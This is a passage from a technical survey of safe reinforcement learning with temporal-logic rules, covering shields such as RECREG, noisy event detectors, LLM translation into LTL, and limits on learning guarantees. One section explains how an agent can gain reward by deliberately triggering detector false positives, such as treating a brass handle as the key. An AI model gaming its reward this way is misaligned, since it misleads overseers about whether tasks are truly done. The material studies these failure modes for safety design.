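
*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the permitted risk among the steps of an episode. It works on product states and enforces regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations a finite automaton can detect. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching the failure state.

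The backup policy learns only from a cost of 1 for each step in the failure state. The method discounts these costs only after a failure, so a late failure counts as much as an early one. This resembles the single cost on failure that was missing from the ACQL ablation, except that here the cost trains a separate policy.

At each step t:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on.
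3. If the estimate is below a threshold ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.
4. The task policy assigns the value zero to a rejected action, so that it learns to stop proposing it.

The last step assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a rejected action could look better than an allowed one. The returns in one test environment are negative, so the rewards as reported there don't meet this assumption.

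Under the main safety theorem, the probability of a violation is at most ε if the thresholds sum to at most ε and the backup policy, used alone from the start, has a risk below ε. As stated, this bound seems to leave out part of the risk. Suppose ε is 10%, with thresholds of 5% for each of the first two steps. The robot's first move is unavoidable and carries a 9% risk. It then chooses a move with a 4% risk, which the shield allows because it is below 5%. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or 12.6%. The bound holds if the designer subtracts the backup policy's own risk from ε before setting the thresholds.

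How early the robot is safe depends on what the program knows about the environment:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | known transition probabilities | from the first episode |
| Model-based | probabilities estimated from experience | after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | risk learned directly from experience | in the limit of unlimited experience |

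In all three modes, the danger of an action has to become apparent within some finite number of steps H. In the model-based mode, the number of visits required to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of environment states, where ε′ is the permitted estimation error. For 100 states, ten steps and an error of 0.001, this product is ten billion. The bound is for the worst case, and far fewer visits may be enough in practice. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the robot's safety during those visits, so only the exact mode removes the original problem of violations in training.

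### RECREG's results

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs the transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | Safety: RECREG, ProbShield | Return: RECREG, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | 95.1%, 99.0% | −21.4, −26.0 |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 100%, 97.8% | 1.00, 0.93 |
| ColourBombV2 | 99% | 99.7%, 98.5% | 26.3, 19.0 |
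| MiniPacman | 99% | 99.7%, 99.3% | 0.995, 0.966 |

RECREG had the higher return every time. Each method fell short of the required safety in one environment, by no more than the reported margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to how it divides the risk among possible next states, which gives the agent a much larger set of actions to learn.

Dividing the allowed risk equally over time can block actions that the total limit would permit. Suppose a robot may violate a rule in 5% of episodes and each episode has 100 steps. An equal division permits a risk of only 0.05% per step, so the shield blocks a crossing with a 2% risk even if the robot takes no other risk. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget. After each step, the program subtracts that step's chance of causing an immediate violation. The robot can then make the crossing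 and still have a budget of about 3%.

This update has a weakness when violations are delayed. Suppose each attempt at a shortcut has a 4% chance of putting the robot in a ditch, and a robot in the ditch always breaks the rule one step later. No attempt carries an immediate risk, so the budget stays at 5% as long as the robot misses the ditch. The shield would then keep allowing attempts, and the chance of a violation over 50 attempts would be 87%.

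RECREG also has a version for large environments, which trains neural networks to predict what will happen next. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. Under one rule, once the submarine has left the surface, it may return only with a diver on board, and it must never run out of oxygen or be hit. Picking up a diver therefore lifts the prohibition on surfacing. Under a second rule, the submarine must reach the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton needs about 30 stages to count them.

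RECREG earned more reward than the two constrained methods in the comparison and had a low violation rate under both rules. The first rule is a weak test because it largely describes good play, and even an unconstrained agent seldom broke it. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, which used a threshold of 1% per step in episodes of 27,000 steps, so the thresholds add up to far more than 100%.

### Effects on learning

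Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents, despite having fewer allowed actions, did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their tests and usually learned faster. One reason is that an agent can submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for the rejected actions at the same time.

In a grid world with walls and bombs, a shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty never did. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In a custom version of Seaquest, the shield stopped the submarine from surfacing without a diver while it had enough oxygen, but did not change the learning curve.

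These results come from favourable conditions. The grid-world shields used exact models and took at most two seconds to compute, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's internal state. With a coarser model, a shield has to allow for more possibilities, so it blocks more actions and may keep the agent from reaching the best policy. The reward in the charging task was lower for a different reason. The robot had to leave the goal region to visit a charger, so any method that met the deadline would have lost some reward too.

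The agent may also come to depend on the shield. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer has to decide which action to reward. If the unsafe action is rewarded, the agent may keep proposing it because the shield always replaces it with a useful one. Penalizing the rejected action discourages this, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

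## Sensors that lift a prohibition too early

The Seaquest shield could read the game's internal state, but a robot in a flat has to work out from a camera or touch sensor whether it has the key, and will sometimes be wrong.

If the detector wrongly reports "key", the automaton for (¬storeroom) U key moves from "waiting" to "done". The storeroom is then no longer in the avoid set, so the robot goes in and sets off the alarm, while the automaton records a success. Later correct readings don't fix the error, because no transition leads out of "done". A shield that uses the same automaton would also let the robot in.

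The opposite error, missing the key, does less harm here because the storeroom stays closed and the robot can go back and try again. In the parcel task, where visiting the yard imposes a prohibition, a missed detection is the dangerous error because the robot then carries mud onto the carpet. A detector should therefore require more evidence for events that lift a prohibition than for events that impose one.

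### How errors add up

Suppose the corridor is longer, so that the robot takes 20 readings before it reaches the key, and each reading independently has a 1% chance of being a false positive. The chance of at least one false "key" by step 20 is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and by step 100 it would be 63%. One false reading is enough to lift the prohibition too early, since the stage never changes back. To keep the chance to 0.1% over 20 steps, the designer needs a detector that gives a false positive about once in 20,000 readings.

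An accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the events it reports if those events are rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor in an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. But when it reports coffee, it is right only 65% of the time, because most cells have no coffee and any of them can produce a false report. With a single key cell instead of two coffee machines, the figure would be 48%.

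Checking again helps if the errors are independent. If the robot stays in the same cell and the sensor reports the key a second time, the probability rises from 48% to 98.9%. But errors often have a common cause. A camera that mistakes a brass door handle for a key will probably make the same mistake on the next frame, so ten readings are hardly better than one.

### An incentive to find false readings

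The 18% figure is calculated as if the robot runs into the detector's errors by accident. If the detector also determines the reward, a learning agent has an incentive to seek them out.

In the corridor with the distant key, the correct path has a return of only 0.109 (with γ = 0.9). Suppose a brass handle sits two cells to the left of the start, and the detector always mistakes it for the key. The robot can walk to the handle, turn round and cross the wet floor to the exit in six moves, for a return of 0.59. It avoids the penalty for crossing early because the reward machine is already in its "has key" stage. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it only reduces the return from crossing without going to the handle first.

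Random errors can have the same effect. Suppose the detector gives a false positive on 3% of readings, wherever the robot is. A robot that can stand still then does better by waiting next to the wet floor for a false positive (worth 0.19) than by setting out for the key and turning back if the detector fires on the way (worth 0.17).

This incentive disappears if the designer computes the training rewards from the simulator's true state, but that isn't always possible. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), an agent first learns a labelling function from a fixed set of labelled trajectories, then trains on new tasks with rewards it computes from its own labels. This saves people from writing a detector for every proposition, but any error in the learned labels becomes an error in the reward.

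Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, are another common source of such judgements. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scoring an attempt 5 out of 5 while the robot was still holding an object above the towel where it belonged. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked to answer "yes" or "no" reported success too often. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 attempts.

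False positives also harm learning more than false negatives do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by flipping some rewards at random, and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached the same conclusion for agents that follow instructions. These papers study rewards for success rather than release conditions, but deciding whether the robot has the key is the same kind of judgement. A stricter threshold removes doubtful detections, but it doesn't help when the detector confidently mistakes a brass handle for the key.

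### Three ways to estimate the stage

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent should do when it can't be sure which stage of a task it has reached. In the main example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells in its grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two apart, but it starts with an estimate of how likely each cell is to contain gold, and for one of the pyrite cells that estimate is 60%. The task has no prohibition, but the robot can be wrong about "has gold" in the same way that an agent can be wrong about "has key".

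They compare three methods:

| Method | How it estimates the stage | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | accepts each reading as true and updates the automaton | a single wrong reading affects every later step |
| Independent belief updating (IBU) | keeps a probability for each stage and treats every reading as new evidence | repeated readings with the same cause inflate the probability |
| Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) | predicts the stage from the whole history | the predictor has seen too few examples of this task's transitions |

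With the naive method, the robot counts a cell as gold if the estimated probability is at least 50%. It often dug in the nearby pyrite cell and then went straight to the depot. With IBU, it dug in the same cell over and over. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, IBU calculates the chance that the robot has gold as 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is 51% after two and 97% after ten. The correct figure stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change what the cell contains. For TDM, the researchers updated the probability only on the first dig in each cell, and the robot learned to dig in several different cells before it left.

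Li and colleagues also ask whether each method could be right if the model behind its readings were as good as possible. All three could be if the agent observes the full state of the environment, but only TDM could be if part of the state is hidden. Their counterexample for IBU is abstract, but it fits the key task well. Suppose the robot picks up something that is equally likely to be the key or a bottle opener, then looks more closely and sees a bottle opener. The probability of "done" should fall from 50% to zero, but IBU can only move probability along the automaton's transitions, and none leads out of "done". The naive method can't even represent the initial 50%.

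The other experiments used two grid worlds with image observations and a simulated robot car, with eight training runs per method. The researchers trained the models that supply the readings on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment. In the two grid worlds, they kept improving these models during training.

In the first grid world, the agent had to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. It had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light if it entered the junction in reverse. Because the light was red less than half the time, the naive method registered no violation in those cases, and the agent often reversed through the junction, including on red. With IBU and TDM, the agent waited for green.

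In the second, the agent had to enter a kitchen, finish whichever of three chores were not yet done, and leave the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, which the agent could check only from inside the kitchen. IBU treated every step in the hallway as another independent chance that the chores were done. After ten steps, it gave each chore a 98% probability of being done, so the agent wandered outside the kitchen and never went in. The naive method worked here because it treated a chore with a one-in-three chance of being done as not done.

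In every environment, TDM performed almost as well as an agent given the true labels. Agents that relied on memory, with no estimate of the stage, made little progress in any of them.

All these agents received the true rewards during training, so the robot got no reward for delivering pyrite. The failures therefore came only from giving the policy a wrong estimate of the stage. If the detector had also computed the rewards, the robot would have received a reward for delivering the pyrite.

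TDM needs a predictor for each automaton, trained on histories with the true stages. This is manageable for a single task, but an agent like GenZ-LTL would need a new predictor for each unseen formula. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data to learn, and an early entry into the storeroom could well be one of them.

The robot car needed to touch a pillar of the right colour. All three methods learned to do this, although only TDM estimated the stage accurately on random trajectories. The detectors' readings were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range, and the trained cars drove closer. An agent can sometimes act to make its readings more reliable. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) makes this part of the objective by having the agent choose what to observe to reduce its uncertainty about properties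 of the task, such as whether its trajectory satisfied a formula.

### Uncertain labels in 2025 and 2026

Most research on temporal-logic tasks still assumes perfect labels. *PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that both the field and its own method make this assumption, and leaves uncertain labels to future work. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), which runs formulas on real robots, also needs a known labelling function during training.

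Some methods learn the labels along with the behaviour. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a labelling network together from images and occasional rewards, and reports results comparable to those with true labels. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) also learns the automaton from experience, so it doesn't need a given formula. Both methods rely on correct rewards, so a person or system still has to recognise success.

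Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine from unreliable labels and give the policy a probability for each stage. In their main tests, only the sensors for the first subgoals were unreliable, and their detections were right 90% or 80% of the time. The agents matched those given a hand-made reward machine at delivering coffee and at delivering both coffee and mail. They also learned to visit four places in order at 90%, but less reliably at 80%. An earlier method that treats every reading as correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with unreliable ones. As the sequence of places grows, error-free examples become exponentially rarer, so at 80% performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

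They found that when all the sensors were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the correct hand-made one, which suggests that an exact automaton isn't always best. With the correct machine, small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up at every step until the program ended the episode as if the task were complete. The learned machine accumulated these errors more slowly.

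The method updates its probabilities in the same way as IBU, so it has the same flaw. In an example from the paper, a robot keeps bumping into a wall next to a coffee machine, and its estimated probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments. But they assume that the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, and none of their tasks lifts a prohibition partway through. In a task that does, an unjustified 0.96 could be enough for a robot to enter the storeroom too early.

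### Mistakes in the formula

Perfect labels are no help if the formula is wrong. Suppose the designer of the corridor task writes "always not wet" instead of "not wet until key":

G ¬wet ∧ F exit

The exit is on the far side of the wet floor, so no path satisfies this formula. The designer will notice the mistake because the robot never finishes. A formula that permits too much is harder to notice, because the robot completes the task and the automaton records no violation.

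A designer might also write the storeroom rule as G(¬key → ¬storeroom), "whenever there is no key, stay out". This works if "key" means that the robot is holding the key. But if "key" is true only in the porch, where the key hangs, the formula permanently closes the storeroom, because the robot can't be in both places at once. The "until" formula works in both cases because its automaton records the visit to the porch. Swapping the two propositions in the "until" formula is a worse mistake, because (¬key) U storeroom requires the robot to enter the storeroom before it may fetch the key.

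People often make mistakes of this kind. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how learners and researchers understand temporal logic and found that translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors. The researchers, who worked in fields such as formal methods and robotics, made mistakes similar to those of the learners.

Language models can do the translation, but their measured accuracy varies greatly with the test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula and uses the propositions supplied with the task.

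| Translator | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |

The general-purpose models erred mainly by using names that didn't match the supplied propositions, or by inventing new ones. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also reports that accuracy drops severely when a translator has to connect the formula to a concrete world.

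GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models, and these requirements had deeply nested conditions. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models given a few examples in the prompt translated most of the requirements perfectly or nearly so. Their typical errors included reversing an "if … then" and omitting half of a rule, such as the part about who may only listen in a call. Schön and colleagues tested 20 off-the-shelf models and found them much less accurate than models they fine-tuned for the task. Without fine-tuning, only large cloud models reached usable accuracy.

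According to *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success falls as the formula gets larger, its temporal operators nest more deeply and its automaton gains states. The length of the English sentence has a less consistent effect. A single "not a until b" has three stages and one temporal operator, so it should be among the easier cases, while a chain of five changing prohibitions should be harder.

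A designer can easily check a formula against example trajectories, which the 2025 benchmark supplies for this purpose. For the storeroom rule, the examples could be one run that fetches the key and then enters, and another that enters first. The correct formula accepts the first run and rejects the second. "Always not storeroom" rejects both, and the version with the propositions swapped accepts only the second.

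### Would a penalty avoid these problems?

A designer who writes a penalty by hand needs a rule such as "subtract p if the robot is in the storeroom and hasn't had the key". This rule uses the same detector and memory as the automaton, so a false key detection turns off the penalty just as it lifts the prohibition. In a simulator, the designer can compute either the penalty or a reward machine's reward from the true state, but the trained robot still has to estimate its stage of the task in the real flat. A permanent penalty on the storeroom would need no key detector, but it would still penalize the robot for entering after it has had the key.

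Penalties do have an advantage when the stage is uncertain, because they let the agent weigh the risk. Suppose entering the storeroom brings a reward of 1 with the key and a penalty of p without it. At a 65% probability of having the key, entering is worth 0.65 − 0.35p, so if p is well above 1.86, the agent should go back and check that it has the key. A hard rule needs a separate threshold for how certain the agent must be. ACQL and GenZ-LTL work with one definite stage, so they have no probability to compare with such a threshold. The agents of Li and colleagues both keep probabilities over the automaton's stages and learn from rewards and penalties.

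A programmer can reverse a condition in the rule as easily in a reward function as in a formula. The example trajectories would expose the mistake in either form, but they would not show whether p is large enough.

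## Rare events: what cannot be guaranteed when learning an "until" task

Even with perfect sensors and the right formula, a robot must learn from experience how its environment behaves. An event that happens once in a million steps will probably not occur during training, but it can determine whether the robot ever satisfies a rule that has no deadline.

Suppose the storeroom key is in a cabinet with a worn button. Each press releases the key with a chance of one in a million and otherwise changes nothing. A robot that presses forever gets the key with probability 1, unless the mechanism is broken and the chance is zero. The probability that a working button produces nothing in 100,000 presses is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. In about nine out of ten experiments of that length, the robot therefore can't tell from its records whether eventual success is certain or impossible.

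This does no harm while pressing the button is the robot's only option. But suppose the cabinet has two unmarked buttons. One releases the key with a chance of one in a million per press, and the other sets off an alarm with the same chance. The task is (¬alarm) U key. A robot that keeps pressing the same button is certain to eventually succeed or fail, depending on which one it chose. After 100,000 presses, the robot has probably seen neither event and can only guess. For at least one of the two possible wirings, its chance of choosing the right button is no more than about 55%.

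### A guarantee that no algorithm can give

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use pairs of environments like these two wirings to prove a general limit on a standard kind of guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples (observed moves) may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

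Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists only for finitary formulas, where some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. An example is "stay off the carpet for 100 steps". "Not a until b" and its weak version are not finitary, because as long as neither a nor b has happened, either could still happen at the next step.

For a rare transition with probability p, their lower bound on the number of samples N is

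N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 10%, this gives 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1.6 million if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. The designer doesn't know p, so can't choose a number of samples in advance that is sure to be enough. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help, because the robot still has to wait for the rare event.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 1,000 presses, using them all on the right button yields the key with a probability of 0.1%. A robot that guesses wrong never gets the key, but its chance of success is still within 0.1 percentage points of the best policy's.

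Checking a finished policy has the same limitation as learning one. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed to certify that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1 must depend on the transition probabilities.

### What this means in practice

The theorem is about the worst environment, and many environments are much easier to learn in. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on an environment like the two-button cabinet, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. With enough samples, the algorithms found near-optimal policies with high probability, but the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell. A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether the robot has trained on enough samples.

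The theorem doesn't undermine the robot experiments described so far, because their episodes ended after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000 or 10,000, and any task with a time limit is finitary. It is also compatible with convergence proofs such as the one for Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, which guarantee convergence only with unlimited experience.

The limit matters most when a robot will work for much longer than anyone tested it. Suppose it slips into the storeroom on average once in a million crossings of the hall. A test of 100,000 crossings will probably show no slip, but a fleet that makes ten million crossings will almost certainly set off an alarm.

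Formal guarantees can also require far more data than a useful system needs. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations before they happen. In its driving tests, some moves from one situation to another had probabilities below one in 100,000, so the strongest guarantee required an impractically large sample. The monitor worked well with much less data, which is encouraging for common events but provides little evidence about events too rare to appear in the tests.

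Objectives that aren't written in logic can have this limit too. Yang and colleagues note that rewards averaged over an endless run have a similar problem. It also arises when a designer writes no formula and only asks for the lowest probability of ever entering the storeroom without the key.

### Why a discounted reward can state the wrong task

Discounted rewards do allow PAC guarantees, because events far in the future hardly affect the return. One could therefore translate the formula into a discounted reward on product states and learn from that.

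Suppose the robot can grab the key from a hook above an alarm wire. Grabbing succeeds at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets off the alarm. The robot can instead press a safe button that releases the key with probability 0.01 per press. Pressing until the key appears always satisfies (¬alarm) U key, so it is the better policy. But with a reward of 1 for the key and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, grabbing is worth 0.9 and pressing only about 0.50.

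Pressing is better when γ is above about 0.9989. If the button works only once in a million presses, γ must be within about 0.0000001 of 1. The right discount factor therefore depends on the environment, as the right penalty did in the corridor.

Suppose a designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and wants a discounted reward for which every optimal policy is also optimal for the task. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks as simple as "eventually reach b", no reward and discount factor achieve this for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can use the entire history.

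The proof exploits the fading of later rewards:

1. Start with an environment where action 1 reaches the goal at once and action 2 never does. The reward must favour action 1 by some margin.
2. Find a time t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half that margin.
3. Change the environment so that action 2 also reaches the goal eventually, but almost never before t. Its return hardly changes, although it now succeeds with certainty.
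4. Give action 1 a tiny chance of failure. It still has the higher return, but action 2 is now the better choice.

Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for rules that forbid something forever. The large finite penalty of Massiani and colleagues does not contradict this, because its size depends on the environment.

A long-run average avoids the fading. If the robot earns 1 for every step after it satisfies the "until" rule, its average reward over an endless run is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. The expected average therefore equals the probability of success in any environment.

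But this correct reward is as hard to learn from as the formula. Suppose a robot must stay out of the storeroom forever and can park in one of two places near its sloping threshold. It never rolls in from the first, but from the second it has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling in at each step, so it eventually will. An error of one millionth in the estimated probabilities can make the robot choose certain failure over certain success. Efficient learning relies on the property that a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in reality. Littman and colleagues use a similar example to explain why plain temporal logic lacks this property.

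Discounted rewards have that property. Alur and colleagues use the difference to prove that no step-by-step translation of the rule into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the rule.

### Tasks that never end

A rule such as "keep returning to the charger" has no final success to reward. Rewarding each visit measures how often the robot visits, not whether it will keep returning. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two policies. One is certain to make progress every ten steps, while the other has a 50% chance of making progress at every step and a 50% chance of making none. If progress earns a reward of 1 each time, the expected averages per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the reward favours the policy that fails half the time.

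Hahn and colleagues instead end the episode with probability 1 − ζ at each visit, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and count this ending as a success. A robot that keeps visiting forever will eventually reach such an ending, but a robot may also reach one on a route where the visits would later stop.

Suppose one route takes the robot past the charger 40 times and then traps it. Another lets the robot return to the charger forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps it before its first visit. With ζ = 0.99, the first route counts as successful with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, so the robot correctly chooses the second. If the first route passes the charger 400 times before the trap, that probability rises to 98% and the robot wrongly chooses the first. ζ would have to be above about 0.994 for it to choose the second.

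Hahn and colleagues prove that a high enough ζ always gives the right policy. ζ is high enough if 1 − ζ, multiplied by the largest expected number of such temporary visits, is smaller than the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. A designer who doesn't know the environment won't know either of these numbers. According to Alur and colleagues, a related method with two discount factors has the same difficulty.

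If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, however, every ζ gives the right answer in theory, though a learner may still need a high value in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested a choice between two chains of states, one with many temporary successes and a dead end, and the other ending in lasting success. At low values of ζ, the learner rated the chains equally after 20,000 episodes and chose between them at random. Its estimate for the dead end reached the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999. At that setting, a robot has to visit its charger 10,000 times on average before an episode counts as a success, so the reward arrives very late.

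### Making the task finite

Littman and colleagues make the task learnable again by changing what the operators mean. In their geometric temporal logic, each operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Not a until b" requires b to happen before the operator expires, with no a before b. "Always" requires its condition to hold only until the operator expires. If the chance of expiring is one in 1,000 per step, parking in the safe place satisfies the rule with probability 1 and parking in the unsafe place satisfies it with probability 0.999, so confusing the two lowers the probability of success by only 0.001.

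For the same reason, the robot has little incentive to avoid the slow danger. The expiring "until" also makes the robot impatient, as discounting did. At an expiry chance of 1% per step, it again prefers the 90% grab to the button that always works in the end. Because running out of time and setting off the alarm are both failures, the robot gains by taking risks to save time, like the earlier robot on the slippery short cut.

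A fixed time limit avoids this steady preference for faster success, but the designer has to know how long the task should take. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which studies two learning opponents, gives a rule for choosing the limit. If the expected time to reach the goal is at most L steps, a limit of 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. For L = 100 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 10,100 steps and the probability changes by at most one percentage point. For the cabinet, where L is a million, the limit is about 100 million steps with the same ε.

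### Knowing something about the environment

The designer can keep the original formula if the environment has a known lower limit on its nonzero transition probabilities. For the two-button cabinet, if p is known to be at least one in a million, about 1.6 million presses are enough for a 90% chance of choosing correctly, because the robot sees a decisive event in 80% of experiments and guesses correctly in half of the rest.

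Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, show how much another kind of knowledge helps. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and a known upper bound B on the expected time before the robot settles into its long-run behaviour. To reach a goal while keeping the risk of a violation below a limit, an algorithm then needs about B/ε² samples for each state and action, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

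With B = 1,000 and ε = 5%, B/ε² is 400,000. But the guarantee allows the robot to exceed the risk limit by ε, so a designer who cares about a risk of 0.1% needs an ε of about 0.1%, which raises B/ε² to a billion. The rare event also remains a problem. In the cabinet example, B is itself a million, because that is how long the robot can expect to wait. For tasks that require returning to a place forever, Wagner and colleagues show that the algorithm needs to know both B and a lower limit on certain transition probabilities.

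If the designer knows neither limit, the algorithm can guess, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026). At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples to give a PAC guarantee under that assumption. It also halves the permitted error and failure probability at each stage. If the smallest nonzero transition probability is one in a million, the assumption is true from stage 20 onwards.

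They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. This is stronger than showing that the policies' success rates approach the optimum. In their benchmark tests, optimal policies appeared quickly. The proof doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because the algorithm has no way to detect when it has reached that stage. It may return a bad policy for the cabinet at stage 10, with nothing to distinguish it from a good one returned at stage 25.

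### Hard rules as large late penalties

Many robots must maximise a reward as well as obey a rule. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the goal is to find a policy that earns as much discounted reward as possible among those that satisfy the temporal rule with probability 1.

This problem may have no best policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends cleaning and must eventually return to its dock. It always earns more by cleaning for one more step, but it breaks the rule if it never returns. Zeitler and colleagues therefore look for a policy whose reward is within any chosen distance of the highest possible. They prove that solving an ordinary discounted problem can produce one if the state includes a step counter and the agent is penalized for not meeting the requirement in time. For endless tasks, a visit after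 a certain step may end the episode as a success, much as in Hahn and colleagues' method.

The theorem states that suitable time limits, probabilities and rewards exist. In the experiments, the penalty was

r_max / ((1 − γ)γᵀ)

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and T is the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and r_max = 1, this is about 2.3 million. Discounted back to the start, it is worth 100, the most that the agent could ever earn. If moves have certain outcomes, breaking the rule therefore can't pay. With uncertain outcomes it still can, because a 1% risk of the penalty costs only 1 and may allow the agent to earn more than that.

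Zeitler and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated aircraft that follow a leader. The agent earned rewards for using an experimental controller, but sometimes had to switch to a safe one to reach a target region without a collision. In the third task, two aircraft had to keep visiting the region, but never at the same time. The table gives the success rate in percent for the best policy each method found. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard learning algorithm.

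| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the penalty for missing the target | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| PPO with the penalty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SAC with the penalty | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CPO, a constrained method | 100 | 0 | 12 |

A very large penalty worked here, whereas the penalty of −1,000 failed in the disappearing-obstacle test. One penalised learner even did better than the constrained method, CPO, but CPO was trained for only about two million steps and the others for eight million. The figures also describe the best policies from training runs, and even a policy that succeeded in 100 out of 100 episodes could still have a failure rate of 3%. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training.

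### How much of the case for logic survives

Littman and colleagues wanted a task description that works unchanged in every environment. The formula does, but each way of making it learnable adds a number that, like the size of a penalty, depends on the environment. The consequences of choosing the wrong number differ between methods.

| Number | If it is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|
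| Penalty for a violation | the robot may refuse an unavoidable risk | the robot takes forbidden short cuts |
| Time limit | learning needs more samples | slow but reliable policies count as failures |
| Assumed smallest transition probability | the guarantee no longer holds | learning needs more samples |
| ζ for endless tasks | rewards arrive late | temporary success looks permanent |

Every number except the penalty has a safe direction, in which a mistake only lengthens training. Training may then take too long to be practical, but the robot is still learning the right task. The penalty has no safe direction when some risk is unavoidable. Under (¬storeroom) U key, by contrast, a robot that stays at home has failed, so staying at home is never better than a risky trip when the aim is to maximise the probability of success.

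The formula can also be used to test a policy, however the robot learned it. In the example with the hook and the button, grabbing has the higher discounted return, but it would satisfy the formula only 90% of the time, while pressing would satisfy it 100% of the time, given enough time. A designer can therefore train with a discounted reward, then count how often the policy satisfies the formula to check whether the discount has changed the task. This check finds common failures, but a test of 100,000 presses will usually miss the one-in-a-million failure.

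## Software agents whose permissions depend on earlier steps

If the agent is software rather than a robot, another program can inspect every action before it takes effect and stop violations, including those that never came up in testing.

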